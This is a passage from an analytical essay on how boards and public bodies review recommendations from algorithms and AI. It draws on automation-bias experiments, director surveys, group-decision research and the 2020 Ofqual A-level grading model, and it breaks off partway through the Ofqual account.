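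Comparing each examiner with their own earlier record rules out the explanation that lenient examiners are promoted more often. Examiners also reached each grade after different numbers of years, which helped to separate the effect of less review time from that of more experience. Supervisors assigned applications largely at random, so senior examiners were unlikely to be getting better inventions. IPWatchdog's *Professors Brief Capitol Hill Staffers on Proposal to Weed Out ‘Bad Patents’* (2019) reports that examiners at the highest grade had a 29% higher grant rate than those at the lowest.

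Examiners with less time searched less for earlier inventions and made fewer rejections for obviousness. These rejections take longer than most others because an examiner often has to find several earlier documents and show that combining them would have led an ordinary specialist to the invention. A hurried board might likewise still check the figures in its pack but stop looking for options that the pack doesn't mention. This is an inference, because the study did not involve boards.

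Patent examiners are only partly comparable to boards. The law presumes that a patent application is valid, so an examiner must grant it unless they find a reason to reject it. Less searching therefore leads almost automatically to more grants. A board has no such duty and can reject a plan because it prefers another. But in practice, a board given one recommended plan may also approve it unless somebody finds a serious problem.

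The jobs also differ in ways that could make boards better or worse than examiners at coping with a lack of time. Examiners are specialists who handle many similar applications and must meet a quota, while a board of generalists may close a depot once in ten years. But a board has several people to share the work and can put off a decision. Part of the effect on examiners may come from weaker supervision, because after the last promotions in the study a senior colleague no longer has to approve all of their work.

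### Private use of AI and use the board has agreed

Directors short of time can use software to read for them, and many do so privately, without an arrangement the whole board has discussed. OnBoard's *2026 Board Effectiveness Survey* (2026) reports that 92% of directors had used AI for board work in the previous six months, up from 69% in its 2025 survey. OnBoard sells board software, and its 531 respondents also included chief executives, company secretaries and administrators, so the figure for directors comes from part of the sample. Diligent, which also sells board software, and the magazine Corporate Board Member polled US public-company directors in August 2025. Only 2% had ruled out using AI for board activities, though some of the others may never have tried it.

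OnBoard also found that 60% of directors sat on boards with no formal AI policy, and that 41% had no guidelines. Some of these boards may have informally agreed to the use of AI. But the most common tools were general-purpose ones, ChatGPT and Microsoft Copilot, and fewer than a quarter of directors had used an AI tool made for boards.

Company-approved use of AI seems much rarer. In March and April 2026, Deloitte asked members of the Society for Corporate Governance, a US professional association, about 92 public and 14 private companies. Of the public companies, 47% did not expressly support AI in board work, 25% allowed it but provided no standard tools, and 14% provided approved tools or used them by default. About half had no AI policy specifically for their boards. MFDF's *Deloitte Survey Tracks Corporate Boards' Use of AI* (2026) describes the respondents as directors, but most were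 company secretaries and in-house lawyers, so the survey is better evidence of what companies have approved than of what directors do on their own.

The two surveys can both be right, since most of Deloitte's respondents did not know whether directors had used AI. Some of their comments also suggested that the AI use they reported was by staff preparing papers.

*Bots in the boardroom* (Birchall, 2026) reports that in April 2026 Lloyds Banking Group became the first company in the FTSE 100, an index of the largest companies listed in London, to acknowledge using an AI agent to support its board. Its directors and executives reportedly use the agent to plan agendas and prepare analysis before meetings. Kazakhstan's sovereign wealth fund gave an AI system called SKAI a board seat and a vote, which the country's financial regulator says breaks national law.

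More boards may soon have to decide which of their decisions people should continue to lead. *How AI could raise the standard of corporate governance* (Jørgensen, 2026) cites a finding that 49% of directors are reviewing this. The figure comes from a survey of more than 400 directors, chief executives and finance chiefs by Board Intelligence, where Jørgensen works.

Most of the reported uses involve reading and writing. Of the directors in OnBoard's survey who used AI, 54% used it to summarise board papers and 33% to anticipate questions. Joanne McEnteggart, whose firm administers about 30,000 board meetings a year, told Birchall that boards mostly use it to summarise papers and tidy minutes. She also described a director who had begun asking questions they would never have asked before. Only 8% of Deloitte's public-company respondents knew that their boards used AI for scenario analysis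 or stress testing, and 72% were unsure. None of these surveys gives a figure for directors who used AI to question a model's assumptions or look for missing options.

Summaries could still free time for that work. If they halved the transport board's reading time, the four proposals would need 2.5 hours each instead of 3, or 10 hours in total. The rest of the pack would take 1 hour and 40 minutes, leaving each member 10 hours and 20 minutes for the proposals, so the board would just meet the capacity condition. But the saving would disappear if members had to check the summaries against the papers, and it wouldn't help if they spent the time on something else.

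Private summaries may also make members' views more alike. Andrew Likierman of London Business School told Board Intelligence that he worries about directors deferring to consensus. The firm warns in its article that members who read the same AI summary may arrive with the same first impression. Members who use different tools at home would probably get more varied summaries, but nobody else on the board would know what those summaries had left out. A board that agrees on one tool can at least require every summary to include the main assumptions and rejected options, if the papers contain them.

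OnBoard found that boards with stricter AI rules used AI for more demanding tasks. On boards with an enforced AI policy, 67% used AI to anticipate questions, compared with 12% on boards with no policy. Only 32 respondents came from boards with an enforced policy. OnBoard notes that these boards tend to be larger and better resourced, so the policy may not have caused the difference.

Automating the agenda could affect how long members have to discuss a proposal. Shein (2025), in *Using AI for Board Tasks ‘Completely Bypasses the Chair’s Strategic Thinking’*, reports on *Harvard Business Review* researchers' interviews with 27 chairs of Toronto-listed companies. The researchers warned that chairs could lose influence if AI drew up agendas or summarised discussions. One of their examples was a tool that bases the agenda on how long items took in the past. If the transport board had approved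 its last three depot closures in ten minutes each, such a tool would probably allow ten minutes for the next one.

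## What experiments show about people reviewing algorithmic advice

Experimenters can put a known error into advice and measure how many people act on it, which is impossible with surveys or meeting minutes. Most participants so far have been doctors or volunteers working alone on short problems with right answers. No such experiment seems to have been done on governing bodies choosing between options from software, so the results apply to boards only by inference.

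### Doctors and puzzle-solvers with a faulty assistant

In a 2025 trial, 44 doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. All had taken a 20-hour course that included how to evaluate a language model's output critically. They could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o alongside their usual sources. Half of the doctors got unaltered recommendations, and the other half got recommendations with deliberate errors in three of the six cases, according to *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*. About 70% of the doctors in both groups consulted the model, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*.

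Assessors scored the diagnostic reasoning without knowing which group each doctor was in. Doctors with error-free advice averaged 84.9%, and those with flawed advice 73.3%. After statistical adjustment, the gap was 14 points (95% confidence interval 8.3 to 19.7). If both groups did equally well on the three unaltered cases, the unadjusted gap on the altered ones must have been about 23 points. These doctors had learned that the model could be wrong and were free to ignore it, but many still followed it. The trial can't show whether they would have done better with no advice, because every doctor had access to ChatGPT.

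Shaw and Nave's *Thinking-Fast, Slow, and Artificial* included people with no assistant. Across three experiments, 1,372 people answered 9,593 puzzles adapted from a test in which the obvious answers are wrong. For example, if a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs $1 more than the ball, most people first think the ball costs 10 cents, but it costs 5. Hidden instructions made the assistant right on some puzzles and wrong on others. In the first experiment, compared with having no assistant, accuracy was 25 percentage points higher when the assistant was right and 15 points lower when it was wrong. Using the assistant also made people more confident, even after it had misled them.

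They call this "cognitive surrender", but it can raise average scores. With a gain of 25 points from right answers and a loss of 15 from wrong ones, it would do so if the assistant were right more than 37.5% of the time, assuming that people would behave the same way with a better or worse assistant. But a school board that closes schools once a decade makes too few of these decisions to rely on good plans offsetting a bad one, as someone who solves hundreds of puzzles can.

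Across three experiments, participants accepted faulty AI answers 73.2% of the time and overruled them 19.7% of the time, according to an Ars Technica report quoted in *“Cognitive surrender” leads AI users to abandon logical thinking, research finds*. Some press reports put the acceptance rate at 80%. PsyPost's *High trust in AI leaves individuals vulnerable to cognitive surrender, study finds* reports that when the researchers paid people for each right answer and told them how they had done, the rate of rejecting faulty answers rose from 20% to 42%, still less than half.

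People can do worse with an assistant that is usually wrong than they would alone. The Next Web's *AI advice made people three times less accurate but twice as confident* describes a 2026 study in which researchers deliberately used a weak model, so that nobody could defend relying on it as sensible. People with access to the model answered 9% of questions correctly, compared with 27% for people without it. Only 3% admitted that they did not know, compared with 44% without AI. Payment raised the figures for people with AI to 16% and 8%. The drop in admitted ignorance may matter more to a board than the wrong answers, because a member who admits to not understanding a ranking gives the others a reason to delay the vote.

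*Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* describes another trial, which tested whether warnings help. Seventy-two doctors with AI training each evaluated six cases with optional recommendations from ChatGPT-5.1. Three of the recommendations contained serious planted errors. Half of the doctors also saw how accurate ChatGPT had been on a standard test, and a traffic light beside each recommendation showing the average rating from three other language models. These doctors scored 7.6 points higher than the rest, with a confidence interval of 1.4 to 13.9, so the true benefit could be substantial or very small. A board could copy the traffic lights, but they would give false reassurance if the other models made the same mistake as the model giving the advice.

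### What makes an error hard to catch

In a randomised experiment described in the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, 2,784 people reviewed labels that they believed an AI system had suggested. They were less likely to fix wrong labels if fixing them took extra effort, or if they had a favourable view of AI. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, similarly found that people defer more to an algorithm as its output becomes harder to verify. This effect could be stronger on a board, because checking a ranking of forty clinic sites could take an analyst days, whereas checking a diagnosis takes a doctor minutes.

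Expertise helps people catch bad algorithmic advice, but much less than one might hope. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes a study in which Dratsch and colleagues asked 27 radiologists to rate 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestions were wrong, the share of correct ratings fell from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced radiologists, and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. The error rate was artificially high, so these figures don't predict how often radiologists go wrong in practice. Board members may know their town or industry well, but few will have had much practice spotting bad output from a planning model.

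Explaining a recommendation doesn't reliably stop people from deferring to it when it is wrong. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness* reports that written or visual explanations sometimes increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. Boards should therefore be careful about treating a well-argued board paper as evidence that somebody has checked the model. Research on time pressure is also mixed, and *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026), a study of automation bias in pathology, concludes from earlier work that the effect of time pressure may depend on the task. Giving members more time should allow more checking, but it might not make them less likely to defer.

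### Rejecting good advice

Reviewers also reject correct advice. *What is Human in Judgment?* (2026) compared people at the US Military Academy at West Point with the general public on an identification task. Participants used a guide to make their own identification, then received advice and could change their answer. The researchers counted a switch to incorrect advice as automation bias, and found rates of 9.0% in one sample and 3.9% in the other. In both samples, people were more likely to dismiss correct advice than to accept incorrect advice.

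These rates are far below the 73.2% in Shaw and Nave's experiments. The tasks were very different, but the order of events may also have mattered. People at West Point committed to an answer before they saw any advice, while Shaw and Nave's participants could ask the assistant before they had thought about the puzzle. This gives some support to Bell's suggestion that directors form a view first and then use AI to check it. INSEAD Knowledge's *How Forward-Thinking Boards Are Using AI* describes a chair who had a model re-examine four conclusions that the board had already reached. The model confirmed three, and the directors debated the fourth further.

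Doctors also gained little from a model that outscored them. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, by Goh, Gallo and colleagues, reports a 2024 trial of 50 doctors in family, internal and emergency medicine. They had an hour to work through up to six cases, either with a language model or with only their usual resources. Those with the model had a median score of 76%, and the others 74%, a difference that could be due to chance. The model on its own scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, according to *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI*.

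Researchers had seen this pattern before language models became common. Green and Chen (2019), in *Disparate Interactions*, asked people recruited online to predict the behaviour of criminal defendants awaiting trial. The participants who saw an algorithm's risk scores still made worse predictions than the algorithm did, and they could not judge their own accuracy or the algorithm's. They also responded to the scores in a racially biased way, raising their risk estimates for Black defendants and lowering them for white ones. Human review can therefore add a new bias to a decision.

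*When Combinations of Humans and AI Are Useful* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) combined the results of 106 experiments. On average, people working with AI did better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than whichever of the two did better alone. The combination tended to beat both when people were better than the AI, and to do worse than the AI alone when the AI was better. The losses were mainly in tasks that required a decision, while tasks that involved creating something tended to show gains.

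That difference supports using people and software together to generate options more than it supports having people review a finished ranking. It doesn't mean that a board should leave the choice to the better performer, because Vaccaro and colleagues compared performance on tasks where experimenters could define success in advance, whereas a board often has to decide what success means. Their averages also come mostly from systems much weaker than those of 2026.

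### Errors that consist of something missing

Human review catches many errors in text that software has written. *For the record*, a review of software that drafts medical notes, cites a study of speech-recognition notes in which human checking cut clinically significant errors from 63.6% to 7.8%. But the paper warns that omissions may be especially hard to find, because the reader has to recognise that something is absent. A doctor who was in the room can remember that the patient mentioned chest pain, but board members have no such memory because they weren't present when the software dropped an option.

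Software has trouble with omissions too. In *How Well Does AI Peer Review Work?*, Litvak (2026) planted 100 errors in ten psychology papers and ran the papers through several AI systems. The best system found 71, the worst found 30, and all of them together found 93. The seven they all missed were pieces of information that Litvak had deleted. A board could catch more errors by running its pack through several systems, as long as somebody had time to examine false alarms, which Litvak didn't count. But that check is weakest for missing information, and an option that software excluded is missing from the pack in much the same way.

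Outside experiments, even basic facts about review are hard to establish. *From authoring to editing*, an article about trainee doctors who use AI to draft notes, points out that published studies don't show whether reviewers are competent at reviewing or whether they do it at all. *Generating Real‐World Evidence From AI Deployed in Health Systems* notes that a light edit could mean that the draft was good or that nobody read it closely, so the number of changes is a poor guide to how well people review. Researchers face the same difficulty with boards that almost never amend a proposal.

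### Whether discussion corrects the machine

A board could be much better at review than one doctor because it has several people who might spot an error. Suppose each of seven members has a 30% chance, independently of the others, of noticing that a site ranking ignores rush-hour travel. There is about a 92% chance that at least one member notices, but only about a 13% chance that a majority of four or more do. If a single member can persuade the others, the board will nearly always correct the mistake. If members vote on their first impressions, the board will correct it less often than one member working alone.

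Discussion could raise 13% towards 92%, but the most relevant experiment is discouraging. *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?* (Chiang, Lu and colleagues, 2023) compared groups and individuals who used an AI model to judge whether defendants would reoffend. The groups relied on the model more than individuals did, whether it was right or wrong. Groups were more confident than individuals when they overturned a wrong recommendation. The groups' decisions were also fairer by one measure, which compares accuracy across groups of defendants.

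Groups may rely more on a model because its recommendation is the one thing that every member has seen. If two people disagree, the recommendation adds support to one side. This explanation is speculative, but it fits older research on how groups share information. Stasser and Titus (1985) gave each group member some facts that everyone had and some that nobody else had, so that the best choice was clear only if the group pooled them. Groups in such experiments spend much more time discussing the facts that everyone already has. *Twenty-Five Years of Hidden Profiles in Group Decision Making* (Lu, Yuan and McLeod, 2012) combined 65 studies and found these groups eight times less likely to reach the best answer than groups whose members all had full information.

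Every board member can see the model's ranking in the board pack, but one member may know something the others don't, such as that two schools could share a kitchen. The board benefits from that knowledge only if the member mentions it and the others take it seriously. A chair could help by asking each member for an objection or a missing option before anyone discusses the recommendation.

Groups can also assign someone to disagree. In a follow-up, *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), Chiang and colleagues added a language model that argued against either the AI's recommendation or the group's majority. They found evidence that arguing against the recommendation could help groups rely on it more appropriately, with little added workload in most versions. Discussion may therefore be a better check when someone has to argue against the AI's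 recommendation. But both experiments used groups that researchers had assembled for a short task. Directors who have worked together for years might find it easier to disagree, or they might avoid disagreeing to protect their relationships.

### Choosing only from what the system allows

In most of these experiments, people could give any answer they liked. Directors who have to choose from a shortlist have less freedom. Eleni Straitouri, Manuel Gomez-Rodriguez and colleagues examine that situation in a series of studies, using systems that show a person several possible answers and require the person to pick one.

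Suppose people have to sort distorted photographs into 16 categories, and a model gives each category a probability. The researchers first run the model on, say, 99 photographs whose correct categories they know, and sort the probabilities it gave to the correct categories from highest to lowest. If the 90th probability is 5%, the system offers people every category with a probability of at least 5% when they see a new photograph. The correct category will be on the list at least 90% of the time on average, provided the new photographs are similar to the test ones. Statisticians call this method "conformal prediction".

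The length of the list depends on the model's confidence. If it gives "cat" 60%, "dog" 25% and "bear" 10%, and the other 13 categories share the last 5%, the person chooses between three animals. For a very blurred photograph, the list might have nine categories. But a board pack typically has two or three options, whether or not there was good reason to rank them above the next ten.

Straitouri and Gomez-Rodriguez (2024) tested these lists on 2,751 people in *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*. People did better when they had to choose from the list than when they could ignore it, probably because they could not reliably tell when the list was wrong and often chose options outside it when they should have trusted it. The cut-off has to suit the people as well as the model, and the paper presents a way to learn it from people's actual choices.

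An invented example shows why an intermediate list can work best. Suppose a person would get 75 of 100 photographs right without help.

| What the system offers | Lists with the right answer | Wrong answers it corrects | Right answers it spoils | Total right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All 16 categories | 100 | 0 | 0 | 75 |
| Long lists | 98 | 5 | 1 | 79 |
| Short lists | 90 | 12 | 4 | 83 |
| Only the model's top answer | 80 | 16 | 11 | 80 |

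Short lists help this person because they remove tempting wrong answers. On the four photographs where the short lists do harm, the person would have picked the right category, but the system had removed it. *Controlling Counterfactual Harm in Decision Support Systems Based on Prediction Sets* (Straitouri, Thejaswi and Gomez-Rodriguez, 2024) presents a way to limit how often this happens and finds a trade-off between avoiding harm and raising accuracy. In the example, someone who would accept no more than one such error in 100 answers would have to use the long lists and get only 79 answers right.

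A later study, *Narrowing Action Choices with AI Improves Human Sequential Decisions* (2025), used a series of connected decisions instead of photographs. In it, 1,600 people played a game about containing wildfires. When an AI system greatly limited the actions they could take at each step, they did about 30% better than people who played without help, and slightly better than the AI alone.

These studies are the best experimental argument for letting software narrow a board's choices. A director who saw all 220 ways to close three schools might well choose worse than one who saw a dozen good ones. But the researchers could set the cut-off only because they had photographs with known answers or a game with a score. Nobody has a comparable record of past school closures with the correct plan known for each, so a district can't tell how often its shortlists omit the best plan or when a member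 would have chosen better from the full list.

### A board of language models

*Aye, robot* (Stern, 2026) describes an experiment in which researchers at the business schools INSEAD and Wharton compared six boards of human executives with a seventh made up of AI chatbots. Every board had the same agenda and business problem, and the researchers kept a transcript of a two-hour meeting. Independent experts and AI assessors then rated the boards on eight criteria, including decision quality, use of facts, depth of exploration and the chair's performance. The AI directors were separate software agents that interacted through a structured memory system, according to INSEAD's summary of *Can AI Boards Outperform Human Ones?*, the article on the experiment.

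The AI board did better on almost every criterion. Assessors said the human boards made little use of the papers they had received beforehand, and that they "hesitated and circled around options". The AI board cited figures from the papers, resolved inconsistencies between them and set out next steps. It did worse on the informal and interpersonal aspects of governance.

The complaint that people had ignored their papers is believable, given how little time directors have to read. The comparison is much weaker evidence that the AI board made better decisions. It included only one AI board, and a second run of the same software might have gone differently. Some assessors were AI systems, and Kim and colleagues found that automatic evaluators can favour familiar arguments. The problem also had no known right answer, so assessors could judge only how well each board appeared to decide, and a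 clear resolution with targets and deadlines would score well even if it was a mistake.

The criteria may also have penalised some useful behaviour. A human board that keeps returning to the same options may be badly organised, or it may have realised that none of them is good enough. If none is, the board should send them back, but an assessor looking for a clear decision might mark the board down for that. The published descriptions don't mention the organisers deliberately leaving out an option, so the experiment can't show whether either kind of board would have noticed a missing one.

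A simulation also leaves out most of the duties, relationships and knowledge that shape a director's real decisions. The AI directors had no legal duties, no customers to face and no chief executive they would meet again next month. They knew the company only from the papers, so they could not draw on things like what staff say about a factory whose reported figures look good. The human executives were in a simulation too, and may have prepared less than they would for a real vote.

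The two lead researchers don't propose replacing directors. Stanislav Shekshnia of INSEAD told Stern that AI could summarise papers or suggest more options when management offers only one. Suggesting options fits the experiment better than the headline comparison does, because a board can benefit from an extra option even if the software that suggested it is bad at evaluating options.

### Ben Green's case against oversight rules

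Governments often respond to worries about an algorithm by requiring a person to review its output. *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), by Ben Green, who ran the risk-score experiment with Chen, examined 41 such policies. It argued that people mostly can't do the reviewing the policies expect of them. It also argued that the policies make flawed algorithms seem acceptable, because officials can point to human review instead of fixing or abandoning the algorithm. When something goes wrong, the blame may then fall on the reviewer rather than on the officials who bought the system or the company that sold it.

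In *State v. Loomis*, a 2016 Wisconsin case, Eric Loomis objected that the judge who sentenced him had seen a risk score from a company that kept its method secret. The state's supreme court allowed judges to use such scores, with warnings about their limits, partly because judges would still make the decision. Green and Chen's results suggest that leaving the decision to judges may offer less protection than it appears to, though their participants were recruited online and were not judges.

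The usual reply is that review fails when done badly, and that organisations can do it well. Article 26 of the EU's AI Act reflects this view. It will require organisations that use high-risk systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training, authority and support.

The experiments partly support this reply. In Shaw and Nave's puzzles, payment and feedback doubled the rate at which people rejected faulty answers, but people still failed to reject 58% of them. Traffic-light signals helped doctors. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations* cites recent work suggesting that doctors may gain more from a language model if they have training in AI or use it as part of a collaborative routine. But the doctors in the Pakistani trial were misled despite 20 hours of training, though without an untrained group for comparison,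 it is unclear how much the training helped.

The authority to reject a recommendation seems to be the least useful of the proposed remedies by itself. Participants in most of these experiments were free to overrule the machine but often didn't. The Israeli boards could likewise reject their chief executives' proposals but seldom did.

These experiments measure mistakes, so they don't test Green's second claim, that a review rule protects officials from criticism. That claim is about how institutions behave, and it applies fairly strongly to governing bodies. If a health board approves the top-ranked clinic site 7–0, people who object to the ranking will be told that an experienced board considered it. The vote adds to the ranking's authority even if no member knew how access was measured.

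Green wanted agencies to justify using an algorithm before they adopt it, with evidence that any human review they plan will work, and to submit that justification for public approval. Unlike a clerk who reviews one case at a time, a governing body can refuse to use a model at all. Before relying on a model's plans, a school committee could ask for evidence that people like its members can find faults in them, perhaps from a trial with planted errors. On present evidence, no supplier could cite a study of boards in response.

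### Decisions without an answer key

Researchers can count errors in pathology and puzzle experiments because those tasks have known right answers, but the school district's choice between plan A, which saves the most money, and plan C, which keeps schools easiest to reach, has none. A member who accepts the software's recommendation of A might be deferring to it or might care more about savings. The usual measure of automation bias, which counts right judgements that people change after wrong advice, can't distinguish between these explanations. Shaw told PsyPost that his experiments were "a clean demonstration of the phenomenon rather than a complete map" of how people use AI.

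Experimenters also give participants a problem that is already defined, with all the facts they need. BCG Henderson Institute, a consultancy's research arm, argues that laboratory results are hard to extend to executives, who face changing problems that nobody has defined for them, often with poor data. A school board with a budget gap may first have to work out whether its problem is too many buildings, too few pupils or an expensive bus contract. Skill at checking a ranking of school closures would not help it identify the problem.

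Simulated businesses come closer to strategy because each round's decisions affect the next. In Cambridge Judge Business School's *New research* (2024), AI beat human players on profit and market share in a simulated car industry but handled unpredictable events badly. Unlike players in a simulation, a water company's board has no agreed score to judge its options by when it weighs lower bills against fuller rivers.

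Slow feedback could make boards worse than participants in experiments at judging a model. Someone solving puzzles can learn within minutes that the assistant was wrong. A reservoir takes years to build, and by the time anyone can tell that demand is lower than forecast, most of the directors who approved it will have left. Nobody will know how the rejected plans would have turned out. But boards can also visit a site, hire an adviser or postpone the vote, which the experiments didn't allow. They could do much better than the participants if they used those powers, though no experiment has measured how often they would.

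## Two public bodies that approved modelled results: Ofqual and Boston's school committee

Participants in experiments have no statutory duties and face no pressure from ministers. Two public bodies that did face real pressure left records of what they approved. In 2020 the board of Ofqual, England's exam regulator, approved a statistical model that set A-level grades, then abandoned those grades within four days of releasing them. In 2017 Boston's school committee approved a policy on school start times, and the city dropped the resulting timetable within weeks.

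Both cases are famous because they went wrong, so they can't show how often such approvals fail. There seems to be no count of the bodies that approved modelled results without trouble. Ofqual used a statistical model and Boston an optimisation model, rather than language models, so people could in principle write out every rule either system followed.

### How the model turned rankings into grades

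Ofqual oversees the exam boards that award GCSEs and A levels. Pupils take GCSEs at about 16 and A levels usually at 18, and universities use A level grades to choose students. In March 2020 the education secretary, Gavin Williamson, cancelled that summer's exams because of the pandemic. Teachers instead sent the exam boards a "centre assessment grade" for each student, the grade they thought the student would most likely have achieved. They also ranked the students in each subject, without ties.

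Teachers are more optimistic in some schools than in others, so Ofqual had the grades adjusted by a model, a process it called standardisation. For each subject in a school, the model started from the school's past results. It corrected these if this year's students had done better or worse in earlier exams than their predecessors. This produced a distribution of grades, and the teachers' ranking determined which student got which grade.

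Suppose a school has 20 physics students, and its record implies two As, six Bs, eight Cs and four Ds. The teachers award five As. The model gives As to the top two students in the ranking and Bs to the next three, however strong their work was. At a school whose record implies no As, even the student ranked first gets a B. One brilliant student hardly changes the average for a group of 20, so the correction for earlier exams doesn't help much. Ofqual called students like this "outliers".

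### What the minister had ruled out

The Education Committee's *The Impact of Covid-19 on education and children’s services* (2020) transcribes a September 2020 hearing at which MPs questioned Ofqual. Roger Taylor, Ofqual's chair, said the regulator had first advised ministers to hold exams with students spaced apart. Its second choice was to delay the exams, and its third was to use calculated grades. It had also suggested a teacher's certificate that would not imitate an exam grade. Julie Swan, the director responsible for GCSEs and A levels, said Ofqual had warned in its advice of 16 March that adjusting teachers' estimates fairly for all students would be "challenging, if not impossible".

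According to Taylor, Williamson then cancelled exams and chose calculated grades without consulting Ofqual further. He issued his formal direction on 31 March. In a letter to the committee's chair that August, Ofqual (2020) said the direction required it to maintain standards as far as possible, so that national results would be similar to the previous year's. The direction ruled out the two kinds of exam and the certificate, and made it hard to use teachers' grades unadjusted, because they were much higher than normal results.

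The board had some legal freedom. Taylor said Ofqual must follow a minister's direction unless it directly contradicts Ofqual's statutory duties. Those duties are to keep grades valid, maintain standards from year to year and command public confidence.

The board first discussed the model on 25 March, according to Ofqual's *Board Meeting* (2020). Members asked whether the model was too complex and whether a simpler one would work. Staff replied that they couldn't tell until they had more data. Members also asked about online exams, which staff thought impossible for these subjects in the time available. The board then delegated the job of developing proposals and consulting on them to the chief regulator, Sally Collier, who was to consult Taylor.

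The minutes are an imperfect record of what members knew. They rarely identify who asked a question, and Ofqual redacted many passages. The drafts for meetings between 13 May and 29 July came up for approval only on 16 September, according to Ofqual's *Board Minutes* (2020). The board had abandoned the grades a month earlier, so the people who approved the minutes knew the outcome, though nothing suggests that anyone rewrote them. Ofqual published the minutes in October.

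### May and June: choosing a method

On 13 May, staff proposed that the model should rely more on a school's past results than on its teachers' grades where this would give students the grades they would most likely have achieved. A member asked about a sliding scale that would give standardisation more weight in larger schools. A school that enters four students a year for German, for example, has too few past results to predict much. Michelle Meadows, the director in charge of the model, agreed to consider the idea, according to Ofqual's *Emergency Board Meeting* (2020). Members also asked whether the model would take account of characteristics such as gender, and Meadows said it would not.

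The board made several choices that day that affected individual students. It decided the model should ignore trends, so an improving school would get no credit for its improvement. Some large school chains had objected to this, although the main representative groups supported it. The board moved transparency and simplicity to the end of its list of aims, to avoid putting simplicity ahead of accuracy. It also decided to consult the exam boards on the final details, but not the public.

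Members then delegated the final decisions on the model to Meadows, in discussion with Mike Cresswell, a board member who chaired a group of outside experts. The board asked to hear about key decisions as the work went on. Ofqual redacted one of the board's eight resolutions on the model because it contained legally privileged information.

A week later, members considered whether schools could appeal by showing that that year's students were unusual. Only some schools had commercial test results that might support such a claim. Members agreed that accepting these results would cause more unfairness than it removed, according to Ofqual's minutes of 20 May. They asked staff to keep looking for another kind of appeal for exceptional cases.

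On 3 June the board compared two ways of building the model. "Direct Centre-level Performance", the method described above, starts from a school's past distribution of grades. The alternative, regression, would predict marks or grades from a statistical relationship fitted to earlier data. Ofqual's minutes list the topics of the presentation, including how accurately each method predicted grades and how results differed by type of school, gender, ethnicity, social deprivation and special educational needs. The outside experts preferred the first method. Members asked for a review of it and a comparison with teachers' grades, and adopted it "unless later notified of any significant technical or equalities issues".

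This was more choice than the Israeli boards usually got from their chief executives. But Meadows told MPs that Ofqual had tested 11 or 12 approaches. These may all have been versions of the two methods that the board compared, although the minutes don't make this clear. All of them were meant to predict exam grades as accurately as possible, so testing them could not have shown that the public might prefer a less accurate method that never overruled a teacher.

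The accuracy tests also had a weakness. Staff used earlier years' data to predict the 2019 grades, then compared the predictions with the real grades. Teachers had not ranked their students in 2019, so Ofqual's researchers ranked them by their exam marks, as they explained in the technical report published on results day. In 2020 teachers would make some mistakes in ranking, so the model was likely to be less accurate than in the test. The published minutes don't show whether members knew this.

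Ofqual's minutes show that by 17 June the model had a sliding scale, with provisional limits of 5 and 15 students. In the version Ofqual used, very small groups got their teachers' grades, groups above the upper limit got grades from the model alone, and groups in between got a mixture of the two. The scale resembles what the member had suggested in May, though the minutes don't record whether the question prompted it. The board also decided that subjects with fewer than 100 candidates nationally would use teachers' grades.

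Members knew that teachers' grades in small groups would probably be higher than standardised grades elsewhere. They accepted this as slight grade inflation that would not disadvantage students in larger groups. But a private school with six Latin students could keep most of its teachers' grades, while a state college with 150 psychology students could not. At the September hearing, an MP said this rule had increased the number of top grades in private schools but not in comprehensives. Taylor replied that standardisation had reduced private schools' advantage. Both could be right if the MP was comparing the results with the previous year's and Taylor was comparing them with the teachers' grades.

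At the end of the discussion on 17 June, the board was "fully supportive". It left another technical decision to Taylor, Cresswell and Meadows, who would report back. The meeting lasted about four hours, and its agenda also included the annual accounts, a risk register, appeals and plans for the following year's exams.

### July: the first results

Members saw provisional results on 9 July, when staff had 75% of the data. Teachers' grades were 12% above the 2019 results at A level. When the model changed a grade, it usually moved it by one step. According to Ofqual's minutes, members expected intense scrutiny and recognised that some people would be unhappy. They then discussed how to reassure students and parents that the results were fair across schools. Some outsiders had already said teachers' grades should count for more, but Ofqual maintained that its model was the fairest approach.

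At least one experienced outsider warned the government directly. Jon Coles, the head of a chain of schools, sent Williamson a letter about the grading on 10 July, which the Covid inquiry has published as *Letter from Jon Coles (United Learning)* (Coles, 2025). The head of a school trust later told the inquiry that Williamson had responded to his concerns by saying it was "too late to do anything", according to edCentral's *‘It’s too late to do anything’*. This is one person's recollection, and Williamson may remember the conversation differently.

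On 23 July, three weeks before the A-level results came out, Meadows had not yet given Ofqual's board data on how the grades would affect individual students. According to the minutes, she would do so once staff had collated it. Judging by the published parts of the minutes, members had mainly seen averages and comparisons between groups until then.

Ofqual's board got the main figures on 29 July. The model would lower 39% of teachers' A-level grades, leave 59% unchanged and raise 2%. In biology it would lower 51%, including 6% by two grades. Members asked where teachers' grades had been most accurate, but staff didn't have the answer with them.

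At the same meeting, members discussed outliers. According to Ofqual's minutes, these were hard to define because students differ from their school's record by varying amounts and any cut-off would be arbitrary. The board asked for more work on how appeals could help outlying students.

### August: from reluctant approval to withdrawal

The board returned to outliers on 4 August. Members were "very concerned" that these students would get unreliable grades, but "accepted reluctantly" that there was no valid and defensible way to correct the grades before results day. They would have to be corrected afterwards, through appeals. Staff explained that when teachers' grades differed from a school's record, the data alone could not show whether the students were unusual or the record was too short to rely on. Ofqual redacted three passages of these minutes as legally privileged, including one just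 before this explanation. Taylor later told MPs that the legal advice had been extremely clear that extra rules for outliers would involve arbitrary judgments.

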